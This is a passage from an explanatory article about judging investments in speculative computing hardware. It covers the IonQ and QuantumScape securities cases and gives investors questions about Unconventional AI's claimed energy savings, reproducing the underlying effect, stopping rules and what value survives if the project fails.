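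IonQ did worse on its statements about orders. In September 2021, three weeks before the vote, it tripled its forecast for that year's contract bookings from $5 million to $15 million and presented this as evidence of growing demand from business customers. Nearly all the increase came from a deal with the University of Maryland, which owned IonQ shares and leased the company its headquarters. The judge found that the executives' repeated failure to connect the new forecast to the Maryland deal supported an inference that they had misled investors intentionally or recklessly. That claim also failed, but only because the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that the truth about the bookings had caused their losses.

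The shareholders lost their appeal. In *Anthony Defeo v. IonQ, Inc*, Judge Agee (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that they had still not shown what caused their losses. Scorpion's report combined public information with anonymous quotations that Scorpion could not authenticate, so the court did not accept that the report had revealed any new truth to the market. Paul, Weiss' *Fourth Circuit Holds That Securities Fraud Case Based on Short Seller Report* calls this a "high bar" for lawsuits based on such reports.

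The appeals court never ruled on whether the 32-qubit machine existed, so its decision supports neither IonQ's roadmap nor Scorpion's attack on it. IonQ's later machines are better evidence. In January 2024 the company announced one with 35 usable qubits by its own measure, compared with the 22 it had expected. An investor who relied on Scorpion and dismissed IonQ's technology in 2022 would have been too pessimistic, even if the 2020 announcement was premature.

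Companies take a greater legal risk when they describe what a device has already done than when they predict what it will do. QuantumScape, a solid-state battery developer that also went public through a SPAC, was sued over how it described its cells' performance in tests. A federal judge in California let most of the case go ahead in 2022, and the company later settled for $47.5 million. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were false. But the wording of an announcement is useful to readers because companies' lawyers know that "we measured a thousandfold saving" carries much more legal risk than "we expect a thousandfold saving".

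Unconventional AI is private, so the safe harbour doesn't cover it, but the ban on fraud still applies. It also has no duty to publish a list of risks. Its investors could ask for any information they wanted before they invested, but the public sees only what the company releases.

### Questions to ask before investing

An investor should first establish which physical effect the plan assumes. The company should be able to state it in one sentence with a number and a unit, such as the energy a chip of 1,024 oscillators will use to make one image, including the decoder. If the company expects a future AI to find the effect, the investor is funding a search and should price the investment as one. The company should also list the other conditions the promised saving depends on, such as how much of the whole machine's energy use the new component will replace.

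Then the investor should find out who has reproduced the effect. In the example at the start, one pass raised the chance that the effect was real from 5% to 32%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 81%. Paying another 10 for that second test before building increases the average gain from 21 to 24, because it prevents most of the mistaken builds. If the same team instead repeats the measurement with the same faulty instrument, a false effect will pass again and the chance will stay at 32%.

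Before the investor pays, the investor and the team should also write down which result would end the project. In the example, a failed test lowers the chance that the effect is real to 0.6%, and paying for another such test would lose 15 on average. A team that has spent years on the idea will rarely accept this. Without an agreed stopping point, it can explain each failure and ask for one more chip, as reversible computing researchers did for decades.

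A stopping rule can also end work on a good idea, since this test misses one real effect in ten. The agreement should therefore allow one repeat if the failure had an unrelated cause, such as a badly made batch of chips. Someone who is neither on the team nor invested in a rival should decide whether it did.

Finally, the investor should ask what would be left of the plan if the milestone were missed. The Next Web reports that Unconventional AI wants to run its own computing service rather than sell chips, receiving prompts over an ordinary network and returning answers for a fraction of the usual power. The software, the service and its revenue would all depend on the same energy saving, so they don't spread the risk. But NeuReality's chips manage data for conventional AI processors and would keep some value if the oscillators failed.

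The decision to invest can depend on the value of what a failed project leaves behind. In the opening example, committing everything at once lost 50 on average. If a failed project left behind technology worth 40, the average loss would fall to 12.

Customers should make the same check on their own plans. A data centre operator that signs up for fusion power in 2028 loses little if the plant is late, as long as it keeps its grid connection. If it gives up the connection, it could have no power to run its chips.
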